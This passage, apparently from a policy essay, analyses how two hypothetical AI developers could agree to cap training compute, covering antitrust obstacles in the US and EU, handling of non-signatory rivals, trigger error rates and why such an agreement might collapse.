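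A government could also sponsor the agreement or replace it with a law. Felstead says that if a statute required developers to stop at a threshold, complying with it would not be a conspiracy. The Defense Production Act may offer another route, because it lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants an antitrust defence. The government used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. But President Trump would have to want such an agreement, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he has rejected calls to regulate AI.

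Congress could require the measurement without imposing the limit. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, one proposal would make developers submit to audits by CAISI-licensed organisations, with a penalty of $1 million per violation. That would supply neutral measurers, but the penalty is far smaller than the deposit North and South would need.

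An American exemption would not protect AI developers in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. There is an exception for agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but companies have to judge for themselves whether they qualify. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, though its guidance does not bind courts. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, therefore slightly overstates the problem in writing that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver. The Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that a slowdown would meet some scepticism there.

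North and South should therefore put the measurements and the consequences in separate contracts. The measurements could begin after legal review, while the consequences would wait for a statute or an exemption. In the meantime, each company could independently decide and publish how it would respond to a bad result. This is legally safer, but either company could change its policy the day before a result arrived.

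### Developers who do not sign

A third company, West, could keep training while North and South wait. Organising a boycott of West by chip makers and cloud companies could also break antitrust law, so North and South could instead add a release clause that raises their own limit if West exceeds it.

The chair would have to estimate West's compute from outside evidence, such as chip purchases, with an uncertainty factor of perhaps 2. If West's true figure were 8 × 10²⁶, a trigger at 10²⁷ would release North and South by mistake 26 percent of the time. A trigger at 2 × 10²⁷ would cut this to about 0.5 percent, but West could then train a model with nearly twice the permitted compute before the clause was likely to take effect.

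West may also see the agreement as an attempt to keep it behind. Yildirim reports that Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, called the large developers' request to coordinate "a cartel by another name". North and South could answer part of this criticism by letting anyone join on equal terms and exempting developers far below the limit, but neither measure would persuade a company that expected to overtake North and South.

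### Why the agreement might fail anyway

Sceptics who accept the arithmetic may still doubt that the agreement would survive its first important result. Each company will stay only while staying seems more profitable than leaving. Suppose South's restraint is worth $2 billion a year to North, and breaking the agreement would earn North $5 billion once. If North expects five more years of cooperation, leaving would lose it $10 billion to gain $5 billion. If it expects its next model to make competition irrelevant within a year, leaving would lose it only $2 billion for the same gain. The agreement is therefore most likely to fail when a model is most dangerous. A court might also refuse to enforce the penalties if the contract breaks antitrust law.

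North and South can partly address this by setting the limit well below the point where either expects a decisive advantage, and by measuring during training. A company that exceeded the limit early would then gain less, and the other would have time to respond. The chair would already hold the deposits, and a law could require cloud companies to suspend service after an "above" result, so the penalty would not depend on the offending company's cooperation.

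This is a reasonable answer for companies whose government is willing to enforce the result. It doesn't work for two governments that each expect a decisive military advantage. It also assumes that somebody can tell how far away the decisive model is. North and South may disagree about that more than about any FLOP count.
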